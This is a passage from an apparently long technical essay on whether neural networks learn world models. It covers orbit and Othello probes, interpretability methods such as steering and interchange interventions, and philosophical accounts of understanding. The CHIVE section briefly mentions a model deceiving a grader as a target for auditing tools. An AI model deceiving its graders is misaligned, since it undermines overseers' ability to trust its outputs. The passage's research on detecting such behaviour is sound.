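In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues had the network predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five random samples, which they call galaxies. In the formulas below, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

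| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

For the oracle, the same search returned Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample.

The formulas show that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't describe what the network does. One fine-tuned network produced all five sets of predictions, so it did not switch laws between samples. The search found no short formula that fit the predictions well and returned a different poor one each time. The second formula is practically a constant, because no planet was heavier than 0.001 solar masses, and the third oscillates wildly over the same range.

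The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle was told each planet's mass and no network could work it out from positions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but in these simulations that mass has practically no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The test on our own solar system avoids the problem, because they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. The failure on that test is therefore stronger evidence than the failure on the other.

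### Positions in a row and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues ran the two-score version on rows of two to five positions and on Othello. They compared transformers with RNNs and LSTMs, which are older networks that read a sequence one token at a time, and with the more recent Mamba and Mamba-2. For the rows, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. The scores were high for short rows and fell as the rows got longer. With five positions, the LSTM did best (R-IB 0.782, D-IB 0.921) and the transformer worst (0.483 and 0.677).

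In Othello, the top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time, but the scores were mostly lower than those for the rows. The researchers also fine-tuned the networks on three practical tasks that depend on the board, such as predicting which colour has more discs. Some of the results are below, with those for untrained networks of the same design.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on which colour has more discs |
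|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.228 | 0.990 | 75.5% |
| RNN, trained on Othello | 0.632 | 0.797 | 79.2% |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.468 | 0.896 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2, trained on Othello | 0.653 | 0.694 | 97.0% |

Training on Othello left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, but cut the error on the practical task from 24.6% to 4.4%. The transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board that the two scores did not reflect.

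One possible reason is that a learner can score well without knowing the colour of any disc. A learner that tracks only which squares are filled never treats identical boards differently, and it confuses different boards only when they fill the same squares with different colours. Vafa and colleagues tried to block this shortcut by using openings with the same ten moves in different orders. But the test also included the first few moves of each opening, and those often fill different squares. The scores also depend on the size of the datasets. Reducing them from 500 examples to 10 raised the trained transformer's R-IB from 0.578 to 0.862 and lowered its D-IB from 0.853 to 0.363.

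Vafa and colleagues argue that the scores matter in practice because networks that do better on them transfer better to new tasks. They combine the two scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report that this ratio correlates with accuracy on the three practical tasks at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. These figures leave out the minus signs. I recalculated the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks and got −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher ratio went with worse transfer. Much of this is due to the untrained RNN, which transferred badly but has a ratio of about 23 because its D-IB is so close to 1. No other network has a ratio above 5. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at between 0.5 and 0.8. The published scores therefore give some support to R-IB as a predictor of transfer, but none to the combined ratio.

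### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If the networks don't extrapolate from the board, they may extrapolate from something simpler, such as the set of legal moves. A network that predicts moves only has to represent which ones are legal, and different boards can allow the same moves. For example, in a row of five positions, the middle three allow the same three moves.

To test this idea, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. For the trained transformer, D-IB was 0.458 for the first group and 0.625 for the second, so the network was worse at telling boards apart when their legal moves matched. All five designs showed the same pattern, both in Othello and in the rows. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced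 a board with exactly the right legal moves.

This is good evidence that predicting the next token favours whatever the next token depends on. It doesn't quite prove that the networks group boards by legal moves, since boards that allow the same moves probably resemble each other in other ways. It also doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a linear probe can read almost every disc from a transformer's activations. A network may hold the full board in its activations and still rely mostly on legal moves when it learns something new.

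### Language models

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues describe a small test of three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the size of the force at ten of them. They called this number an "outcome", without saying that it was a force, and asked for its value at the other positions.

The problem in the published prompt is easy once a solver tries an inverse square. At the position (−26.06, −7.01), r² is about 728 and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, so their product is 0.0212. The other visible outcome gives the same product. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212 / 657, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

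Most of the models' answers were poor. Symbolic regression on them gave F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4, and neither formula includes the distance. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and in two of them the force hardly changed along the orbit. A search over all five would mostly reflect differences between systems, such as the planet's mass, so the formulas are weak evidence of how the models treated distance. All three models also have much stronger successors.

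Newer models still seem to have trouble with related problems. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models that take both images and text. They did reasonably well on common-sense questions about scenes but struggled with Newtonian physics. The benchmark scores answers, so it doesn't show how the models would extrapolate from new data.

### The dispute over what the orbit network learned

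Liu and colleagues accept that the orbit network did not learn Newton's description, but they blame the bins for giving it too coarse a map of space and the long context for encouraging it to fit ellipses. When they gave their own networks only two past positions, as ordinary numbers instead of bins, a linear probe could read force from the networks almost perfectly.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. A lack of noise in training may explain this, since ordinary numbers beat bins in Liu and colleagues' simulations only once noise was added.

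Whether Liu and colleagues' networks would pass the test that the original network failed is a separate question. They describe the original result as a failure of forces to emerge in the network's internal representations. But Vafa and colleagues measured the network's behaviour after fine-tuning and didn't examine its representations, because they wanted to know how a network learns.

| | Vafa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
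|---|---|---|
| Orbits | Up to ten planets, stars of many masses | One planet, always the same GM |
| Network's weights during the test | Fine-tuning changes them | Stay fixed |
| Evidence for Newton's description | New predictions follow the true state | A weighted sum of activations gives the force |

The two teams may both be right, because force can be readable from a network that doesn't use it to learn a new task. They also define a world model differently. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) bases its definition on linear probes. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network uses a world model if it turns camera images into a position on a floor plan, and that position is enough to determine the robot's movements. The definition adds conditions to rule out cases where this follows trivially from the data or the task. It applies to a finished network, whereas Vafa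 and colleagues define a world model by what a network does with new data.

Internò and colleagues come closest to comparing the two measures directly. They repeated the original orbit experiment and found that a linear probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force when the network was left unchanged. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. Fine-tuning had left the deeper layers' activations with little resemblance to the originals and had made the planet's speed and distance harder to decode. They conclude that the network had learned a good deal about force and that the test destroyed this knowledge.

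The probe result also counts only partly against the explanation based on bins. With a correlation of 0.91, the probe accounts for at most 83% of the variation in force, so the bins may still have made the representation less precise.

The claim that fine-tuning destroyed the network's knowledge needs some qualification. Internò and colleagues point out that every star in the fine-tuning data had a mass of exactly 1. Such narrow data could hurt predictions for stars of other masses, but it doesn't explain the original failures. In the test on our own solar system, the star was the same in fine-tuning and testing, and the fine-tuning data for the test on 10,000 systems included stars of many masses. When Internò and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, leaving the deeper layers intact, the correlation was still only 0.65, so something besides damage to those layers must account for part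 of the gap. If a network loses information about speed and distance as soon as it starts a new task, that loss also reflects its inductive bias.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. On simulated supernovas, where the networks had predicted poorly, a linear probe for internal energy never reached a correlation of 0.2. Full fine-tuning reached 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task during fine-tuning. A comparison with an untrained network is therefore essential.

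Another difficulty is that Kepler's and Newton's descriptions are equivalent. Liu argues that world models are not unique and that a transformer with a long context has learned Kepler's. A planet's position and velocity and the star's mass determine the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its period, and vice versa. Two inputs that share a state in one description therefore share a state in the other. R-IB and D-IB depend only on which inputs share a state, so they could not distinguish the two descriptions. The version for continuous states can, but only because its oracle is biased toward functions that are simple in terms of position, velocity and mass. A network that extrapolated smoothly in terms of ellipses might look incoherent by that standard.

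### An experiment that would settle it

The deciding experiment would apply both measures to the same networks. No published study appears to have run the inductive bias probe on networks like those of Liu and colleagues. It could go as follows:

1. Simulate orbits around stars of many masses. Train one network on bins, one on ordinary numbers with a long context and one on ordinary numbers with only three past positions. Two positions would no longer be enough, because working out the star's mass requires an acceleration, which takes three positions.
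2. Fit linear probes for force and for the shape of the ellipse while the weights stay fixed.
3. Fine-tune copies of each network on small datasets whose labels depend on force, and other copies on datasets whose labels depend on the ellipse. Let some copies change all their weights and others only the last layer. Use the same labels for the probes.
4. Do the same with untrained networks.
5. Test everything on stars whose masses lie outside the fine-tuning data, and compare the predictions with two oracles, one that works with Newton's state and one that works with ellipses.

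Suppose that probes can read the force from the network with three positions. The fine-tuning results would then separate the competing accounts:

| Result for tasks that depend on force | Account it would support |
|---|---|
| The network with three positions learns them from few labels, and the other two don't | Liu and colleagues: the set-up caused the original failure |
| Networks learn them when only the last layer changes, and fail when all weights change | Internò and colleagues: full fine-tuning destroys what the network knew |
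| No network learns them faster than an untrained one | Vafa and colleagues: accurate prediction, even with readable forces, doesn't lead a network to build on them |

The second oracle would test the claim about Kepler. If the long-context network has learned to fit ellipses, it should learn tasks about ellipses from few labels and follow the ellipse oracle more closely than the Newtonian one.

### Size, and the need to name the world model

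The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary on the original paper, objects to calling a network with 109 million parameters a "foundation model". The largest language models are about 10,000 times bigger, and the experiment can't rule out that one of that size would pass. Vafa limits the claim accordingly in the MIT article, saying the team asked whether models have so far progressed from prediction to world models, not whether they can.

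The commentary also notes that a negative result doesn't reveal how the network makes its accurate predictions. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that someone has to propose a world model before the test can begin. For example, they had to think of legal moves in Othello before they could test for them.

### Learning physics from tables

Some models can learn a new task without any change to their weights, which avoids the problem of fine-tuning. Tabular foundation models do this by taking a table of examples as input and filling in its missing entries. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on data generated from 316 physical equations. Each model received 50, 200 or 2,000 examples and then predicted new points inside or outside the range of those examples.

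The models beat six conventional methods almost everywhere, although their lead shrank outside the range of the examples. Memorised equations probably don't explain the lead, because some of the models had trained only on artificial tables, and the real tables used to train the others included no quantity calculated from a physical formula. A test for signs of prior exposure found none, though it could have missed small effects.

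Their predictions outside the known range were often poor even when they ranked well. In one case, the models received 200 exact measurements of a swing that gradually dies down and had to predict how it continued. All four followed the motion within the measured period, but their predictions flattened out within about half a swing after it. The predictions settled near the resting point, but none kept oscillating.

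Two of the models also made predictions as if exact data were noisy. Three of the models give a range for each prediction, and a range meant to contain the true value 80% of the time should do so however many examples the model sees. The ranges roughly met this standard on noisy data, but on exact data two of the models' ranges contained the true value almost every time, so they were too wide. When a physical law has no noise, each additional example leaves less doubt, and these models' ranges narrowed too slowly.

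Tenachi and colleagues then checked whether the model used physical units. Units can greatly restrict the form of a law. For example, the period of a circular orbit depends on the distance r and on GM, and the only combination of these with units of time is √(r³/GM), so the period must be a constant times this expression. A single example is enough to find the constant. In general, n quantities whose units involve k independent dimensions can form only n − k independent combinations without units, and the law depends only on those. A learner that used units would learn a law more easily when there were fewer such combinations, even if the table had just as many columns.

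The models' errors depended on the number of columns instead. One model, TabPFN-3, had its largest lead on the 26 equations that units determine completely, but all of these are simple power laws, which may be easier to fit anyway. The test is demanding because the tables contain only numbers, and even a physicist could not use units without being told what they were. The results show more clearly that models never trained on a physical law could predict physical quantities well within a known range, so such accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned the law behind the data.

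## Checking that the model uses what was decoded

A network can carry information that never affects its output, like the planet's speed in the two-unit layer. Training doesn't remove this information because it doesn't harm the predictions. Unused information can also be a by-product of something the network does use, as when acceleration is a by-product of accurately predicted positions.

Showing that the network uses a quantity therefore takes an intervention, and researchers have several ways to edit an activation.

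### Steering along a probe's direction

The simplest edit is steering, which adds a multiple of some direction v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. A probe's weights are an obvious choice for v because moving along them raises the probe's estimate, but the best direction for reading a quantity can be a poor one for changing it.

Suppose one unit produces a planet's distance plus its speed, and a second unit produces the speed alone. A planet at 4 AU with a speed of 0.5 has the activation (4.5, 0.5). A probe gets the distance by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). If a researcher tries to change the distance to 5 AU by adding half of those weights to the activation, the result is (5, 0). The probe now reads 5 AU, but the speed has dropped to zero. To change only the distance, the researcher has to add (1, 0),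 which gives (5.5, 0.5).

Steering can also fail completely on a concept that is easy to detect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) examined features found by sparse autoencoders. Some responded strongly to a concept in the input but had little influence on the output, and steering with them had no visible effect on the text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how well a model's output layer separates a concept. This score predicted the effect of steering, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 in three models.

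Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on completing sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Some features responded almost exclusively to one name, but the more selective a feature was, the less it tended to affect the answer (the correlation was −0.56). The model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen of these features removed at once. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still responded to the names but affected the answer much less.

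The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the names could probably affect the output in other ways. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept. Experiments on video models by Joseph and colleagues also suggest this.

### Swapping 1 AU for 2 AU

Instead of choosing a strength, a researcher can take the new value from another run of the same network. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a source input and a target input, copies the part of the activation that carries one quantity from the source to the target, and lets the target run continue. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the edited activation as

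ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D)A(h_target) + D A(h_source)].

A converts an activation into coordinates that separate the quantity from everything else. D keeps the coordinates of that quantity, I − D keeps the other coordinates, and A⁻¹ converts the result back into an activation. In the layer above, A turns (4.5, 0.5) into a distance of 4 and a speed of 0.5. If the source planet is at 1 AU, the swap changes the distance from 4 to 1, and A⁻¹ returns (1.5, 0.5).

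For gravity, take a network that receives the last two positions of a planet, with GM equal to 1 and a time step of 0.2, as in the simulations of Liu and colleagues. The target planet is on a circular orbit at 1 AU. It was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). The source planet is at 2 AU. If the network computes a force from the distance, the swap should cut the acceleration from 1 to a quarter. The next position is approximately

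2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × 0.2².

Without the edit, the acceleration is −1 along x, so the x-coordinate is 2 − 0.980 − 0.04 = 0.980. With a quarter of the acceleration, it is 2 − 0.980 − 0.01 = 1.010. Other uses of the distance lead to other positions:

| What happens to the swapped distance | Next position |
|---|---|
| The network computes a force from it | (1.010, 0.199) |
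| The network keeps the circle and uses the distance in Kepler's equal-areas rule | (0.999, 0.050) |
| The network ignores it | (0.980, 0.199) |
| The edit copies the planet's whole state, not just its distance | (1.995, 0.141) |

In the second row, the planet has to sweep out the usual area at twice the distance, so it turns through only a quarter of the usual angle. The last row is the source planet's next position, which any accurate network would produce, so we would learn nothing about force from that result.

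One swap isn't enough to establish an inverse-square law, since other formulas also fall to a quarter at 2 AU. Swapping in 3 AU should give a ninth of the acceleration, and 1.5 AU should give four ninths. The edit also has to come before the network computes the force. If a later layer works out the distance again from the position, the edit will have no effect even though the network uses distance. The predicted shift is only 0.03 AU, so the network's ordinary errors must be smaller than that, or the researcher must average over many swaps.

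### Scoring the swaps

Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. It treats an algorithm as a description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a way to avoid "just-so" stories about models. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts correctly / all swaps tested

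If Newton's calculation predicts the network's output in 170 of 200 swaps, the IIA is 0.85. Since positions are continuous, the researcher has to decide how close counts as correct. Swapping 1 AU for 1.1 AU moves the next position by only 0.007, so with a tolerance of 0.01, the output would count as correct even if the swap didn't change it. The swaps should change the predicted outcome by more than the tolerance, and the researcher should also report the score that the unedited outputs would get.

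Researchers often don't know which coordinates carry the variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds them by training the mapping A so that swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researchers then calculate IIA on new swaps.

### How small transformers predict a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, combined probes with edits to find out which method small transformers use to predict a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring. They proposed four criteria for saying that a network uses a method with a particular intermediate quantity:

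1. A probe can read the quantity from the activations.
2. Predictions are better where the network represents the quantity better.
3. The quantity accounts for almost all the variation in some activation.
4. Changing the quantity in the activation changes the output as the method predicts.

They developed these criteria on a simpler task, in which a network saw pairs of numbers linked by y = wx and had to predict the next y. The same equation gives a frictionless spring's acceleration from its position. They trained 25 transformers of different sizes, and probes could often read w from the larger ones. But when they edited the activations to set w to 0.5, the edit worked fully in only 4 networks and partly in another 5. In networks that represented the square of w, some outputs matched 0.5 and others −0.5, which has the same square.

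For the spring, each network received a series of positions x and velocities v and had to predict the next pair. The researchers compared three textbook methods. Linear multistep methods combine the rates of change at several past steps. A Taylor expansion adds successively finer corrections to the latest step. The matrix exponential gives the exact answer for a spring with frequency ω after a time Δt:

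x′ = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v′ = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

Each method multiplies x and v by different coefficients, which served as the intermediate quantities. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark tested the fourth criterion by replacing an activation with one rebuilt from these coefficients alone.

| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
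| Correlation between representation and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of an activation's variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

They also rebuilt activations with a different time step, much like swapping 1 AU for 2 AU, and checked whether the predictions changed to match. The matrix exponential again did best, and they conclude that the networks probably use it.

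The other two methods show how a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. When the researchers built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, probes could read the other methods' coefficients about as well as they could from the real networks. The scores of 0.66 and 0.67 could therefore be by-products of the matrix exponential method, which never computes those coefficients.

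Beating a guess of the average is an easy test, and 11 networks passed it even with methods that the researchers think the networks don't use. The matrix exponential for one step is the same formula as the textbook solution of the spring equation, so the experiment cannot distinguish a numerical method from that solution applied one step at a time. The evidence was much weaker with friction, where all three methods together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may have used some other method in that case.

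### Editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a written explanation by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The autoencoder's explanation mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began the second line.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction for steering:

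h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. It worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, including one with a bracketed comment about its own humour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may have captured only part of it.

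The experiment is evidence that the part of the explanation about the rhyme corresponds to something that influences the output. It doesn't test the explanation's other claims, because whatever the two texts have in common largely cancels in Δ. The push might have made "mouse" more likely without replacing a plan. Applying the same push at other tokens would help show whether it did.

### CHIVE: predicting the effect of a changed prompt

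A good explanation should also help someone predict how a model would respond to a different input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to test this on behaviour that nobody had planted. It works in four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses from the target model to each of many prompts.
2. Have another model look for unexpected behaviour in the responses.
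3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour then occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's model Gemma made a coding error because the names of a function's parameters misled it.

A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The researchers checked these estimates against the measured results. Some agents could also make five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. This result held for two target models and three families of predicting agents.

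The tools helped in some cases. For the coding error, the autoencoder's text mentioned a random integer between "min" and "max", which pointed to the parameter names. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their outputs usually described both the behaviour and the relevant feature of the prompt, but the agent could already see these in the transcript. The outputs almost never stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Similarly, an explanation that mentions a heavy star and a short year doesn't show whether the model used the star's mass to work out the length of the year.

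Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and unusual choices in stories. The tools might do better on more sophisticated behaviour, such as deceiving a grader. Investigators also use them to look for suspicions or beliefs that a model hasn't stated, which CHIVE doesn't measure. Still, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

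Doubling the star's mass in a prompt about orbits can show that the model's answer depends on the mass, but not which internal representation carries the effect. Identifying that representation requires editing the model's activations.

### Edits that take the network outside its normal range

An edit can create an activation that no real input would produce. Suppose a network has seen only circular orbits around one sun, where a planet at 1 AU always has a speed of 1 and one at 2 AU always has a speed of 0.71. Swapping only the distance in the first planet's activation produces a planet at 2 AU with a speed of 1. Training did not determine what the later layers should do with that combination.

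Grant and colleagues show that edited activations commonly differ from the model's normal ones. For example, suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. They also found measurable differences between edited and normal activations in three widely used methods, including DAS.

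The difference is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it can also produce the right answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a network chooses class A if any of three units is active. One of these units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and replaces negative results with zero. It outputs 0 for the normal class A activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), so the choice of class A depends on another unit. To turn a class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0), into class A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5 while the other two stay at 0. The network chooses class A as predicted, but only because of a unit that is never active on normal inputs.

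Researchers often check that an edited activation stays close to normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations pointed in almost the same direction as the originals and had 0.91 to 1.10 times their length, within the normal range of variation. The paper also includes a more informative check, which compares edits at different positions in the text. These edits disturbed the activations about equally, but only those at one position had the expected effect.

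Closeness to normal activations can be misleading on its own. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed exactly which edits depended on them. On a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", DAS found the pathways easily. When a pathway worked by pushing individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successful edits relied on it. These false successes tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones, so distance from normal was worse than guessing at identifying them (AUC 0.21 to 0.46).

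Liu and Chen's own test forces every unit after the edit to stay within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test identified false successes well (AUC 0.82 to 1.00) when individual units had left their normal range, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods depended on out-of-range units. This is reassuring, but the check misses almost all cases where only the combination is unusual. In one exception, Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it normally finds in Qwen2.5-7B. It still made some successful edits on a task about matching verbs to subjects, and about 30% of these depended on out-of-range units.

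Grant and colleagues propose preventing the problem by training the mapping with a penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of real activations with the same values of the variables. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to normal without lowering IIA. They caution that the penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

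### When almost any algorithm fits

A high IIA can also come from the mapping itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from every layer.

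This is because an activation then identifies its input. A flexible enough mapping can in effect look up both inputs, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and supply an activation that produces that output. Newton's calculation could therefore score perfectly on a network that only fits ellipses. The flexible probe that computed 1/r² from a planet's coordinates had a simpler version of the same problem.

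The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia language models follow an algorithm that tracks the order of the names in a task like Munigety's. Even untrained models reached an IIA of 100% with a flexible mapping. With a linear mapping, IIA stayed closer to the model's own accuracy as training progressed but was sometimes higher, so even a linear mapping may do part of the task itself.

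Small networks can fit several explanations even without a trained mapping. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers searched exhaustively for groups of units that could hold the intermediate values of two such algorithms. They found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

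Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with parts of the network. They found 85 parts that computed XOR correctly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. In similar experiments, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Orbits allow many more swaps, but Méloux and colleagues found thousands of valid subnetworks even in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten digits.

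### Restricting the mapping and varying the data

Sutter and colleagues suggest using a linear mapping when there is reason to believe the network represents the concept linearly. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed way to do so. Testing the mapping on new material offers some protection. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low.

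To test for Newton's calculation of gravity, a researcher could train a linear mapping on swaps between some distances and test it on others, then do the same for Kepler's equal-areas rule. Repeating both tests on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from the mapping. The results would strongly support Newton's calculation if it alone scored well at the new distances, and only on the trained network.

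Some philosophers and researchers don't require a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, and that physics has different formulations of mechanics with identical predictions. This argument helps less in choosing between Kepler's and Newton's descriptions, because they give different predictions for a new star.

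Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should match their claims to their evidence. A successful probe shows that a concept is readable, while a successful edit shows that changing an activation changes the output under the conditions tested. The edit doesn't show that the network needs that activation, or that no other part of the network could have the same effect. The team examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

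The sparse shift autoencoder can recover the right variables without being told what they are. It learns from pairs of inputs that differ in a few unknown concepts. If the concepts vary in enough different combinations, it provably recovers each one, except for its scale and its place in the list. The unknown scale doesn't matter for a swap, because the value comes from the source run. But if two concepts always change together, the method can't separate them. On circular orbits around a single star, distance determines speed, so even unlimited orbits would leave the two mixed. Elliptical orbits around stars of different masses would let distance, speed and mass vary separately.

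## What accounts of understanding require

Suppose Liu and colleagues are right that their Keplerian transformer, which is given 100 past positions, fits ellipses, and that their Newtonian one, which is given two, computes a force. Suppose also that swapping internal values has confirmed both claims, which probe scores alone cannot do. An evaluator would then know how each network works. Whether either understands planetary motion would still depend on what understanding requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

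### Performance and inner workings

One disagreement is whether understanding consists in what a system can do or in what it has inside. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two invented programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements, while EQUATION computes d = ½gt². On one test LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. If understanding is performance on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling better. But if understanding requires an internal model of how distance depends on time, EQUATION understands falling better, and the scores are only indirect evidence of understanding.

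Supporters of an ability-based account can still prefer EQUATION if they count performance on new cases. If the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but not for 2.5, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. But no finite set of tests shows how far an ability extends. A different problem for model-based accounts is that an internal model may have no effect on behaviour. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and suggest we might hesitate to say this person understands the law.

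They ask anyone who claims that a system understands something to specify the system, the target and the kind of understanding. They don't choose between the accounts.

### Seeing what follows from a theory

The philosopher Henk de Regt treats skill in using a theory as central to understanding. On his view, as summarised in *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023), a scientist understands a phenomenon by grasping an explanation from a theory that is consistent, fits the observations and is intelligible to that scientist. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows Newton's law of gravitation can see that a heavier sun would pull harder, so a planet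 would have to move faster to stay on the same circle, and its year would be shorter.

De Regt and Dieks argued in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003) that which theories count as intelligible can change over time. Christiaan Huygens rejected attraction at a distance, which later physicists took for granted. He could still follow Newton's reasoning, so a person can be able to use a theory without finding it plausible. Similarly, Hubert and Malfatti point out that an astronomer could practise astrology expertly while thinking it is fantasy. They also object that skill in using a theory doesn't include knowledge of what things are made of.

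Neither network can take de Regt's test, because both output only positions. This doesn't show that they lack understanding, since the test gives a sufficient condition for intelligibility and there may be others. The test also doesn't favour Newton over Kepler, because someone who knows Kepler's laws can see without calculating that a comet on a long, thin ellipse spends most of its time far from the sun.

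### Knowing what would change

According to Chen and colleagues, James Woodward holds that grasping how something works means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Stephen Grimm, one of their co-authors, has argued that scientific inquiry aims to explain why something happened one way and not another. Both ideas lead to the testable condition that a system should predict the outcome correctly when something the outcome depends on changes. Barman and colleagues have proposed a benchmark that includes questions of this kind.

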